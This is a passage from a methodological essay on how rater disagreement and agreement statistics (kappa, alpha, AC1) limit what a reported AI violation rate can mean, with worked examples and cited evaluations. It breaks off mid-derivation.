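# How Rater Disagreement Limits What a Reported Violation Rate Can Mean

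## Violation rates, raters and agreement statistics

A violation rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that break a written rule. Developers and outside evaluators use it to summarize how a system behaves. The rule might forbid step-by-step instructions for making a weapon, or require a chatbot to describe a political party's programme without taking sides. To measure the rate, an evaluator gives a rater the rule and each output in a sample, then counts how many the rater marks as violations. The rater may be a person or a language model, and a language model used this way is usually called a judge. If the rater marks 50 outputs out of 1,000, the published violation rate is 5%.

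A second rater would not mark exactly the same 50 outputs. Some differences are slips, such as missing a line in a long answer. Others come from the wording of the rule, since people disagree about how much detail makes a text "step-by-step instructions". Two careful raters can read the same 1,000 outputs and both report a 5% violation rate, yet have marked partly different outputs. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the raters' disagreement. Some evaluators therefore give part of the sample to a second rater and publish an agreement statistic next to the rate.

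No agreement statistic directly measures how far off the 5% could be, and the common ones can give very different impressions of the same labels.

Some terms keep the various percentages apart. The flag rate (p) is the share of outputs that a given rater labels as violations, and it is what a report normally quotes. The true violation rate (π) is the share of outputs that break the rule, on the assumption that each output either does or does not. A rater's sensitivity is the share of true violations that the rater flags. Specificity is the share of compliant outputs that the rater leaves unflagged. The flag rate then consists of the violations caught plus the false alarms:

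p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

In the audit *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models that read both images and text about politically sensitive Chinese subjects. Two judges labelled all 21,708 responses, and three human experts labelled a sample of 200. One label recorded whether a response advanced the Chinese government's official narrative. A majority of the experts flagged 41 of the 200 responses. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 18 of those 41 and 3 of the other 159. Measured against the expert majority, its sensitivity is therefore 0.44 and its specificity 0.98. It gave the same label as the majority to 87% of the sample, but it flagged 10.5% of responses, compared with the majority's 20.5%.

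The experts' majority is not ground truth either, since any two of the three experts agreed on that label only 65% of the time. In most evaluations nobody knows π, and agreement statistics are popular partly because they require only two sets of labels. However, they cannot detect an error the raters share. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey for researchers who label text, treat agreement as necessary for valid labels but not sufficient, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

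### Two raters and 1,000 outputs

Suppose that raters A and B label the same 1,000 outputs under the same rule, with this result:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Each rater has a flag rate of 50/1,000, or 5%. Percent agreement, the share of outputs on which the two labels match, is (31 + 931)/1,000 = 96.2%.

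Two raters who each flag 5% of outputs will agree on most outputs, however they choose which ones to flag. If each flagged at random, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of outputs and neither would flag 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Artstein and Poesio use the same 95-to-5 split, taken from Di Eugenio and Glass, to show that an observed agreement of 90% can be worse than chance.

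Most agreement statistics try to take out this part. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, review nine of them and find that most share one form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. All statistics of this form calculate observed agreement from the table in much the same way, but they define chance agreement differently.

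Cohen's kappa (κ) computes chance agreement from each rater's own flag rate, as in the calculation above. For the example it is

κ = (0.962 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.057 / 0.095 = 0.60.

So the raters achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from random flagging at these rates, and negative values mean less agreement than that. Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for three or more raters, pools all their labels to get one common flag rate.

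Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's α allows any number of raters and handles missing labels. With two raters, two labels and nothing missing, the observed disagreement is 38/1,000 = 0.038. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels differ when drawn without replacement from the pool of all 2,000 labels, which contains 100 flags and 1,900 non-flags. That is 2 × (100/2,000) × (1,900/1,999) = 0.09505, so α = 1 − 0.038/0.09505 = 0.6002.

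α and κ are nearly equal in the example because the two raters flag at the same rate. The formulas in the review by Tian and colleagues show that, as the sample grows, α approaches an older statistic, Scott's pi (unrelated to the true rate π), which gives both raters the same pooled flag rate. Scott's pi equals κ only when the two raters' flag rates are equal. In the example, α and κ therefore differ only by a sample-size term, (1 − κ)/(2N), which is 0.0002. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement metrics for language research, calls α and κ mathematically equivalent for two raters with no missing labels, which is slightly too strong. For practical purposes, a reader can treat them as the same number when two raters flag at similar rates.

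Gwet's AC1 keeps the general form and swaps the chance term. Where κ with equal flag rates uses p² + (1 − p)², AC1 uses 2p(1 − p), which is small when one label is rare:

chance agreement = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.962 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.867 / 0.905 = 0.96

The last statistic, agreement on violations, excludes outputs that neither rater flagged. It is twice the number of outputs both raters flagged, divided by their total number of flags: 2 × 31 / (50 + 50) = 0.62. When one rater flags an output, the other has also flagged it 62% of the time. The same calculation for compliant outputs gives 2 × 931 / (950 + 950) = 0.98.

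The same 1,000 pairs of labels therefore yield 96.2%, 0.60, 0.96 and 0.62. None of these is a miscalculation.

When the raters have equal flag rates, κ and the flag rate together fix the number of disputed outputs. The general form rearranges to 1 − κ = (1 − observed agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), and with equal flag rates 1 − chance agreement is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p). Hence

disagreement = 2p(1 − p)(1 − κ).

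For the example, this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.038, so the 38 disputed outputs make up 3.8% of the sample, compared with a reported rate of 5%. Estimating a range of true rates from these figures requires further assumptions. The formula is useful because papers often report a flag rate and a κ without the table behind them. The same algebra gives agreement on violations as p + κ(1 − p), which is 0.05 + 0.57 = 0.62.

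Two raters may not flag outputs at the same rate, and agreement statistics are poor at revealing when they don't. If A and B still share 31 flags and 931 non-flags, but A alone flags all 38 disputed outputs, A's flag rate is 6.9% and B's is 3.1%. An evaluator who hired A would publish a violation rate more than twice as high as an evaluator who hired B. Yet percent agreement is still 96.2%, AC1 0.96, agreement on violations 0.62 and α 0.60, while κ rises slightly, from 0.600 to 0.603. Which rater flags the disputed outputs matters a great deal for the violation rate, and a reader can see this only by comparing the two flag rates.

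### Why rare violations lower κ

In the example, κ is 0.60 despite 96.2% agreement because violations are rare. If each rater had flagged half of the outputs, still including 19 that the other did not flag, chance agreement would have been 50% and κ would have been (0.962 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.92. The table below holds the 38 disagreements fixed and varies only how often the raters flag outputs.

| Flag rate | Both flag | Neither flags | κ | AC1 | Agreement on violations |
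|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 481 | 481 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 81 | 881 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 31 | 931 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 2% | 1 | 961 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row the raters flagged 39 different outputs between them and agreed on one. Percent agreement is 96.2% there as well.

The table holds the level of disagreement fixed, but raters with a given skill will disagree less often when there is less to disagree about. Suppose instead that skill is fixed, with both raters having a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that once an output's true status is given, one rater's mistake carries no information about the other's. Then κ is 0.78 if half of the outputs are true violations, 0.61 if 5% are, and 0.27 if 1% are. κ falls, even though the raters are equally skilled in each case, because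 a larger share of their flags are false alarms. At a true rate of 1%, each rater correctly flags 0.9% of all outputs and wrongly flags another 1.98%, for a flag rate of 2.9%. More than two thirds of the flags are wrong, and because the errors are independent, the other rater seldom repeats them. Over the same three cases, AC1 rises from 0.78 to 0.95 to 0.96.

Comparing κ between two sets of outputs is therefore partly a comparison of their flag rates. Räz (2024), in *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset*, found this effect in a simulation with data on criminal defendants. He added the same amount of noise to the input data of a model that predicts reoffending, and measured how well the predictions before and after agreed. Measured by κ, reliability was mostly lower for white defendants, whom the model less often predicted to reoffend. Measured by a prevalence-adjusted κ, which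 is twice the percent agreement minus one, it was mostly lower for the other defendants. For the 1,000 outputs above, the adjusted version gives 2 × 0.962 − 1 = 0.92, which equals κ in the top row of the table. If κ is lower for a safer model, some of the drop is probably due only to flags being rarer.

Two evaluations from 2026 had this problem and dealt with it in similar ways. In the audit of vision-language models, Yang and colleagues also had the three experts label whether each response was an outright refusal. Pairs of experts agreed on 97.3% of the responses, refusals made up 5.2% of the labels, and the mean κ over pairs was 0.72. The experts also labeled whether each response was in the same language as the question. Agreement was 99.0%, but the mean κ was only 0.17 (0.16 in the paper's table) because 99.3% of the labels were "yes". Yang and colleagues chose AC1 as their main coefficient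 because κ is known to fall when one label dominates, and they reported κ beside it. AC1 was 0.97 for refusal and 0.99 for language.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how language models convey the positions of political parties before the German and Dutch elections of 2025. Three judges answered yes-or-no questions about each output, and the majority answer became the verdict. The study did not check the verdicts against human labels. On the questions about impartiality, such as whether an answer praises the party's stance or tones down its rhetoric, 96.6% of the verdicts were passes. All three judges agreed in 93.0% of cases, Fleiss' κ was 0.292 and AC1 was 0.950. The same table gives an unusually clear example of how κ can be low when one verdict is rare. On the questions about whether an answer expressed the right degree of certainty, the judges were unanimous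 about as often, in 92.5% of cases, but the verdicts split roughly 36 to 64, and Fleiss' κ was 0.892.

### The case for AC1 and the case for κ

The argument for AC1 is that κ treats raters' agreement on easy outputs as if it could be chance. Suppose that most of the 1,000 outputs are recipes and travel tips that come nowhere near breaking the rule. Two raters who leave them unflagged have read them and seen nothing to flag. Yet κ uses a baseline of 90.5%, the agreement expected if the raters had placed their flags at random, and scores them only on the remaining 9.5 percentage points.

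Gwet assumed instead that a rater is either sure about an output and labels it correctly, or is unsure and guesses at random. Agreement counts as chance agreement only if at least one rater guessed. Since nobody can observe who guessed, Gwet estimated the share of outputs with a guess from how evenly the labels split, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the flag rate. Raters agree by luck in half of those cases, which gives the 2p(1 − p) in the formula. At a flag rate of 5%, this amounts to assuming that at least one rater guessed on 19% of the outputs.

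In practice, a handful of labels can also make κ very low. The published figures for the language label in the vision-language audit imply that about four of the 600 labels the three experts gave were "different language". The figures would fit, for example, if two experts each marked two responses, one of them in common, and the third expert marked none. The κ values for the three pairs would then be 0.49, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.165. Such a low mean would not be good evidence that the experts could not tell Chinese from English. If two raters flag nothing, κ is undefined because its denominator is zero.

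The argument for κ is that a violation rate describes the rare label, and AC1 has very little to do with that label. When p is small, the chance term in AC1 is also small, so AC1 is close to plain percent agreement (0.958 against 0.962 in the example). AC1's correction for guessing also rests on the assumption that a lopsided split of labels means the raters were mostly certain, but such a split can arise in other ways. For example, two raters who each flag 5% of outputs at random, without reading any of them, will agree on 90.5%. Their κ is 0, but their AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095)/0.905, or 0.90.

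κ, by contrast, stays close to a quantity that somebody reporting a violation rate needs. Since agreement on violations equals p + κ(1 − p) when flag rates match, the two nearly coincide for small p. In *Polistemics* the flag rate on impartiality was 3.4%, and the formula gives 0.034 + 0.292 × 0.966 = 0.32. When one judge found a breach of impartiality, another judge picked at random found it too about a third of the time. Peters and colleagues describe Fleiss' κ as unstable at such high pass rates and as an underestimate of agreement. With nearly 57,000 judged questions, sampling noise is not much of an explanation. The low value reflects judges who mostly did not confirm one another's flags.

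Most of the disagreement was over whether an answer softened the party's rhetoric. AC1 was 0.79 on that question, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 on the other four impartiality questions. The judges' individual pass rates ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, so the strictest judge reported a violation rate of 17% and the most lenient 9%. Peters and colleagues therefore decline to interpret the absolute level on that question and use it only for comparisons.

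Simulations have not settled the dispute, because the best-performing statistic changes with the criteria used to judge it. As Tian and colleagues recount, Gwet's own simulation favoured AC1 over κ, judging each by its closeness to a "true" agreement that he had defined himself. Xu and Lorber used three qualitative criteria and ranked a relative of percent agreement first and AC1 second. Grant, Button and Snook scored the statistics by how well they tracked the raters' ability to tell true cases from false ones, and favoured κ and a close relative. All of these simulations also treated the raters as independent of each other, which Tian and colleagues regard as unrealistic for people who share training and look at the same difficult cases.

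A violation rate should be judged by how well raters can tell violations from compliant outputs, which favours κ or, more transparently, agreement on violations. AC1 fairly measures whether the raters followed the rule consistently over the whole set, but a high AC1 is no reason to trust the 5%. The choice of coefficient matters much less when the label is common. In the vision-language audit, the experts applied the label for official narrative in 31.3% of cases, and their agreement was low on every coefficient, with an AC1 of 0.39, a mean κ of 0.32 and a Fleiss' κ of 0.19. The two kappas can differ only when raters apply the label at different rates, because Fleiss' κ assumes a single rate for all of them.

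The best practice is to print the four counts (31, 19, 19 and 931), which takes one line and lets readers compute the two flag rates and whichever agreement statistic they prefer. The next best option is to print separate agreement figures for the positive and negative labels next to κ, an old recommendation from Cicchetti and Feinstein that Tian and colleagues repeat.

### Where the cut-offs come from

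Papers often follow an agreement statistic with a verdict: "substantial", "acceptable", "above the usual threshold". Two conventions lie behind most of these.

In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed descriptive bands for κ, calling values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They based the boundaries on their own opinion and gave no evidence for them. The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.800 belong to Krippendorff's α and come from content analysis, the branch of social science in which trained readers sort texts into categories. By that convention, researchers rely on data with an α of at least 0.800, draw tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard the rest. They are also advised to raise the minimum when a mistaken conclusion would have serious consequences. James notes that the descriptive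 bands have never been generally accepted, and cites later criticism of fixed thresholds as too rigid for subjective tasks.

In the running example, the verdict on the two raters depends on which statistic and which scale one uses. Their κ of 0.60 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but their α of 0.60 is low enough that their labels should be discarded. Their AC1 of 0.96 would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, though that scale wasn't designed for AC1. Artstein and Poesio report a milder case from Di Eugenio and Glass, who observed that the choice between separate and pooled flag rates could by itself move a data set across the 0.67 threshold.

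A deeper problem is that neither convention was based on how much error in a violation rate is acceptable. Suppose two raters both flag the same 50 outputs out of 1,000, and one of them flags 40 more. Their α is 0.69, which clears the lower threshold of 0.667, but one reports a violation rate of 5% and the other 9%. If a model can be released only when its rate is below 6%, the two raters' labels lead to opposite decisions even though they pass the reliability check. The same labels would be more than good enough to decide whether the rate is above or below 30%.

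The same κ can also correspond to different amounts of disagreement. If the raters flag outputs at the same rate and κ = 0.80, the formula for disagreement gives 10% of outputs in dispute when the flag rate is 50%, and 1.9% when it is 5%. As a share of the reported rate, however, the disputed outputs are larger at the 5% flag rate (38%) than at the 50% rate (20%).

### How many double-labelled violations stand behind a κ

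A published κ is itself an estimate from a sample, and for rare violations it is usually a rough one. Its precision depends mainly on how many violations the two raters had before them, and much less on the total number of outputs. A large-sample formula by Bloch and Kraemer, which Tian and colleagues reproduce, gives the variance when flag rates are equal:

variance of κ ≈ (1 − κ)/N × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ)/(2p(1 − p))]

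The flag rate p appears in the last denominator, which is small when p is small. For the running example, the bracketed term is −0.08 + 8.84 = 8.76, the variance is 0.4/1,000 × 8.76 = 0.0035, and the standard error is 0.059. The 95% interval is 0.60 ± 0.12, or 0.48 to 0.72. If each rater had flagged half of the outputs and κ were still 0.60, the margin would be ±0.05.

Few evaluators double-label 1,000 outputs. A sample of 200 is common, and the vision-language audit used that size. With 200 outputs, the example would contain about six that both raters flagged and eight that only one did. The margin grows to ±0.26, so the interval for κ runs from 0.34 to 0.86, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". When violations are rare, the interval can therefore change what a reader concludes. The formula is only approximate at counts this low. For the audit's refusal label, it gives roughly ±0.22 around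 the κ of 0.72 for any one pair of experts. James asks for a confidence interval with every agreement statistic because a point estimate alone overstates precision.

Narrowing the margin in the example to ±0.05 would take about 5,400 double-labelled outputs at a flag rate of 5%, compared with about 1,000 at a flag rate of 50%. Giving the second rater a sample rich in suspected violations therefore makes κ more precise for the same number of outputs, but that κ describes only the enriched sample. The two raters with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would have a κ of 0.78 on a sample in which half the outputs are violations, and 0.61 on one in which 5% are. An evaluator who enriches the sample has to weight the four counts back to their shares in the full set before computing κ, and a reader who finds a κ beside a violation rate should check that both describe the same outputs.

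## Deciding what the percentage counts

Rater disagreement can make a violation rate wrong, depending on what the rate should count. If an evaluator reports that 10% of a model's outputs break a rule, that figure could estimate any of three quantities.

One option is to count true violations, whose rate is π. This assumes that every output has a right answer, so when two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. That assumption is easy to accept for a rule against printing credit card numbers but harder for a rule against taking sides in politics. For the political rule, someone, usually the rule's author, needs the authority to settle disputed cases.

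The majority rate is the share of outputs that more than half of all qualified raters would flag. Whether an output counts depends only on what those raters would say about it. However, the evaluator has to decide who is qualified, since a majority of lawyers may well disagree with a majority of chatbot users. An output also counts in full if 51% of raters would flag it, but not at all if 49% would.

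The average flag rate is the mean of the flag rates that all raters in the pool would report. In this section, p is this average, not one rater's flag rate as before. Defining it requires only a pool of raters, and one label per output is enough to estimate it if the evaluator assigns raters at random. But the average gives little information about individual outputs. An average of 10% can mean that every rater flags the same tenth of the outputs, or that each output is flagged by a tenth of the raters.

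If all raters agree on every output, the majority rate equals the average flag rate, and both equal π unless the raters share an error. When raters disagree, the majority rate and the average flag rate can be far apart. For the official-narrative label in the audit of vision-language models, the experts' average flag rate was 31.3% and their majority rate was 20.5%. An evaluator could have published either number as the rate.

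A developer that tells a regulator its model follows the developer's own rule is making a claim about π. A company that wants to know how often a user will object to an answer needs the average flag rate, with users as the raters. The majority rate suits a platform that removes whatever most of its moderators consider a breach.

### Item flag probabilities

An output's item flag probability, q, is the chance that a randomly drawn rater from the pool would flag it. An output that everyone flags has q = 1, and one that splits the raters evenly has q = 0.5. The majority rate is the share of outputs with q above 0.5, and the mean of q over all outputs is p.

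The spread of q is related to κ. Two raters drawn at random, who label independently of each other, disagree on an output with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaged over all outputs, this comes to 2 × [p(1 − p) − variance of q]. The formula for disagreement in the previous section gave the same quantity as 2p(1 − p)(1 − κ), so

variance of q = κp(1 − p).

At κ = 1, every output's flag probability q is 0 or 1, and the variance of q is as large as it can be. At κ = 0, every output has the same q. A flag rate and a κ therefore give the mean and variance of q, but many different distributions share the same mean and variance.

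If p = 10% and κ = 0.4, the variance is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. The table shows three distributions that fit these values. The middle row uses a beta distribution, a common smooth choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Item flag probabilities | Majority rate | Rate from a majority vote of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| 21.7% of outputs at 46%, the rest at 0% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Beta distribution | 6.4% | 8.1% |
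| About 18% of outputs at just over 50%, the rest at about 1% | 18% | 9.2% |

In the top row, nearly half of the raters object to more than a fifth of the outputs, but no output has a majority against it. In the bottom row, a slightly larger share of raters objects to slightly fewer outputs, and the majority rate is 18%. The highest majority rate possible with this p and κ is 18.4%. The possible range is narrower for the 1,000 outputs of the running example, where p = 5% and κ = 0.60, but if raters A and B are typical of their pool, the majority rate could still be anywhere from 1.2% to 8.8%.

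Many evaluations hire three raters and take the majority label, but the last column shows that this can be a poor measure of the majority rate. The panel's rates in the top and bottom rows differ by less than half a percentage point, although the majority rates differ by 18 points. An output with q = 0.46 gets at least two violation votes from three raters 44% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that such an output lacks a majority, an evaluator would need about 600 raters for that output alone.

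The two extreme rows are deliberately hard cases, in which every contested output has a q close to one half. If most outputs have a q near 0 or 1, a panel of three does well. An evaluator with several labels per output can show whether most do by publishing how many outputs received each number of flags.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the rule forbids step-by-step instructions for making a weapon. One rater overlooks a numbered list of steps. Another sees only the last message of a conversation, "yes, use the second method", and has to guess what the method is for. Both labels are errors, because the first rater would change theirs after a second look and the second would after reading the whole conversation.

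Raters can't resolve vague wording, such as the undefined "step-by-step", by taking more care. Even two raters who accept the same definition can disagree about its purpose, for example about whether the rule is meant to cover a museum's account of how gunsmiths made muskets. A workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, calls a task ambiguous when it lacks the context to infer what a speaker intended, and vague when a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. In either case, the information the rater has may not determine a single correct answer.

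Counting disagreements does not separate these sources, but asking raters to look again can help. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024) had law students mark passages in 200 provisions of EU regulations as obligations, prohibitions, powers and so on, after more than ten rounds of training. The researchers then told the students where they disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and let them revise. Krippendorff's α for prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Since the students had no answer to copy, much of that gain probably came from correcting slips. For powers, meaning the authority to impose duties or grant permissions, α rose only from 0.25 to 0.35.

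One of the researchers then acted as arbiter and corrected whatever he thought contradicted the guidelines. This was supposed to remove the remaining mistakes and leave genuine disagreement. Instead, α went to 0.98 for prohibitions and 0.64 for powers, and Van Dijck and colleagues suspect that he mostly applied his own reading. Each student's count of prohibitions also rose, from about 10 at the start to 13 after the students' own revision and 16 after the arbiter's. These numbers are small, but reporting the final count instead of the initial one would give over 50% more prohibitions, with a nearly perfect α.

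The students also labelled 20 of the provisions a second time. On if-then statements, one student's second labels had a κ of −0.08 with his or her first, although the same student had κ values of 0.71 and 0.79 with the two other students on the full set. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that raters often saw more than one label as justified. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the students relabelled the provisions after the main labelling, and 20 provisions is a small sample.

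### Disagreement as noise and as information

On one view, disagreement is noise around a correct label, and the evaluator's task is to remove it by majority vote, discussion or a tie-breaking rater. For a violation rate, the best argument for this view is that a rule must be possible to break. If every careful reading is valid, a developer can answer any violation with a reading under which the output complies. The view is also right about much ordinary disagreement. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) otherwise want to preserve disagreement, but they object to treating every label as equally valid because all labelling contains some mistakes.

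The opposing view is that a split vote is information about the output. Raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to decide whether a text is sexist or political, and Kraus and Kroll expect their disagreements to follow geographic and demographic lines. If most raters come from groups that a slur does not target, a majority vote can discard the targeted group's flags every time, whereas an average flag rate keeps them. Kraus and Kroll would handle disagreement differently depending on the task. If raters are counting how often a name occurs in a document, a deviating label is a mistake and should be removed. If raters are identifying sexist language, Kraus and Kroll expect a range of answers and would keep it in the analysis.

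For a violation rate, the task alone does not determine whether disagreement is rater error or a difference in interpretation, because one rule can produce both. If the rule's text covers a case, a rater who ignores it is wrong, however many others do the same. If the text doesn't cover the case, a majority vote shows only which reading is more popular among the people hired, and an evaluator who reports the result as π has added an unwritten decision to the rule.

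### When a rater could defend either label

Evaluators usually ask raters to label each output as either a violation or not, even when a rater could defend both labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects which LLM judge evaluators choose. It compares forced choice, in which a rater must pick one label, with "response sets", in which the rater selects every label that could reasonably apply.

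Forcing a choice between two labels can produce different violation rates even when raters interpret the outputs the same way. Suppose that people and a judge both consider 100 of 1,000 outputs clear violations and find either label reasonable for another 200. If people label 50 of those 200 as violations, their forced-choice rate is 15%. If the judge labels 150 of them as violations, its rate is 25%. An evaluator who sees only these labels would conclude that the judge misreads many outputs.

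Collecting more labels of the same kind does not reveal the cause, because people would also report a rate of 15% if they found 150 clear violations and had no doubts. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced-choice labels reveal the underlying response sets only if raters have instructions for what to do when several labels seem right. For a yes-or-no task, it is enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

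Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice human labels, the usual method, can select one that performs as much as 31% worse than the judge their method selects. In one task, judges decided whether online comments were toxic. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when measured against forced-choice human labels. When measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

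This particular reversal is less certain. The raters had given only forced choices, so an earlier version of the study had to assume how often a rater who had not picked "toxic" would have accepted that label as reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues varied that probability and found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the more consistent judge when it was 0.2 or lower, and Mistral Small was when it was 0.3 or higher. The mechanism is well established, but the size of its effect in the toxicity data depends on this unmeasured probability.

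An evaluator can measure it in a new study by offering the third label. In the calculation above, the evaluator would report that 10% of outputs are clear violations and a further 20% could go either way. Readers can use 30% if their policy is strict or 10% if it is lenient.

### Longer definitions

The other way to deal with doubtful cases is to write a rule that decides them. Kraus and Kroll advise against this for vague concepts. They cite a study of television violence in which researchers worked hard to get raters to agree. The researchers' scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

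Another team at the same company has tried it on a large scale. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), from the AI security vendor Cisco AI Defense, replaces the paragraph defining each category of harm with a "constitution", a structured document with required elements, decision steps, exclusions and worked examples. Under the harassment constitution, which is more than 300 lines long, raters should flag only when a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour are all unambiguously present. To find gaps in a constitution, several language models use it to label conversations. Where they disagree, an AI system traces the dispute to a passage and drafts a patch, which a person accepts or rejects.

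People and models read the same constitutions and labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The figures below compare three people with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) by the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group's members disagreed about whether the user intended harm. That question differs slightly from whether an output breaks a rule.

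| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

On harassment, the gap is about 17 conversations against 15. On non-violent crime, it is about 118 against 33, and the question of whether to count piracy requests may explain most of it. Berlin and Swanda give the example of a user who asks how to download a copyrighted film for free, and mention 100 similar cases. The constitution lists piracy as a covered crime, but three of the four people who labelled the set did not flag the request.

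The written rule covers piracy, but the people set it aside, so the models measured better by that standard. Berlin and Swanda also reviewed the 91 cases, across all categories, in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed. They found that people often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of judging each category separately, which is a plain error. But the ruling on piracy affects about a quarter of the 392 conversations, so a reader who sees a rate for "non-violent crime" and shares the intuition of those three people would misunderstand a large part of it.

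On harassment, high agreement came with a narrower rule. The first version of that constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 26 (65%) of the cases that the human labels on HarmBench marked as harassment. Seventeen of those were requests for defamatory material about named politicians, and all four people had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Berlin and Swanda describe this version as "precise but narrow". A later version still missed 48%. The published error rates imply that people labelled about 40 of the 392 conversations (10%) as harassment, while about 20 (5%) counted as harassment under the first version and about 25 (6%) under the later one. An agreement statistic computed within either group would not have shown this difference, since the people were unanimous on most of the missed cases.

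The study's headline result has a similar problem. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the constitutions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. For harassment intent, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 under the paragraph and 0.4 under the constitution. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI itself. But exclusions also make flags rarer, which alone lowers disagreement. Under the constitution, the sample contained as few as 16 positive cases of harassment. If all 16 came from the 200 conversations the researchers had picked as suspicious, they represent about 0.7 conversations per 1,000 in ordinary traffic. The remaining disagreement between Opus and the other large models,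 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000, is about as large as that rate.

The way the constitutions were written also favours agreement, because they were revised until models stopped disagreeing about them. HarmBench and WildChat were kept out of the revisions, but held-out data can only confirm that the models also agree on new conversations, not that the rule covers everything its title describes. Three of the models still produced 191 disagreements on WildChat. In most of those checked by hand, each model cited a different, real provision of the document, and a person could settle such a case only by bringing in a view of how suspicious to be of the user.

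Detailed definitions are still useful for a rate reported as π, because they let readers see the decisions behind it and object to them. The evaluator should name the version of the rule beside the percentage and label the same sample under both the old and new versions. If rater agreement rises while the flag rate falls from 10% to 5%, the outputs that no longer count as violations should be read, preferably by people who did not write the exclusions.

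## Calculating the range of true rates that an agreement figure allows

If an evaluator wants a violation rate to estimate π, the true rate, an agreement figure can help show how far off the estimate could be. How much it helps depends on what the evaluator is willing to assume about the raters' mistakes. Raters A and B from the earlier example each flagged 50 of the same 1,000 outputs, shared 31 of those flags and had a κ of 0.60. Either of them would report a violation rate of 5%, which is p, the flag rate of a single rater.

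### If raters are right whenever they agree

The easiest assumption is that two raters never both mislabel the same output. The 31 outputs that both flagged are then true violations, and the 931 that neither flagged are compliant. Only the 38 disputed outputs are uncertain, so π is between 3.1%, if all of them comply with the rule, and 6.9%, if all of them break it.

A reader who has only a flag rate and a κ can recover these limits. With equal flag rates the disputed share is 2p(1 − p)(1 − κ), and the limits lie half that distance below and above p:

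p − p(1 − p)(1 − κ) to p + p(1 − p)(1 − κ)

In the example that is 5% plus or minus 1.9 points.

If the raters are right whenever they agree, an evaluator only needs someone with authority over the rule to decide each of the 38 disputed outputs, and the range shrinks to a single number. But raters will sometimes make the same mistake by coincidence. If each rater independently misses a fifth of the violations, both will miss one violation in 25. The person who settles disputes won't see those outputs, because the raters agreed on them.

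### If the raters' errors are independent

Independent errors allow for such coincidences. Let a be a rater's sensitivity and b the false-positive rate, or one minus specificity. Suppose for the moment that A and B have the same a and the same b. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the flag rate is

p = πa + (1 − π)b.

Both raters flag a given violation with probability a², and a given compliant output with probability b². The share of outputs with two flags is therefore πa² + (1 − π)b². Two raters who flagged at random would both flag a share of p², and the excess over that simplifies to

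πa² + (1 − π)b² − p² = π(1 − π)(a − b)².

κ measures the same excess. The formulas in the review by Tian and colleagues show that κ equals the ordinary correlation between two raters' labels when their flag rates are equal, and that correlation is the excess divided by p(1 − p). Hence

κp(1 − p) = π(1 − π)(a − b)².

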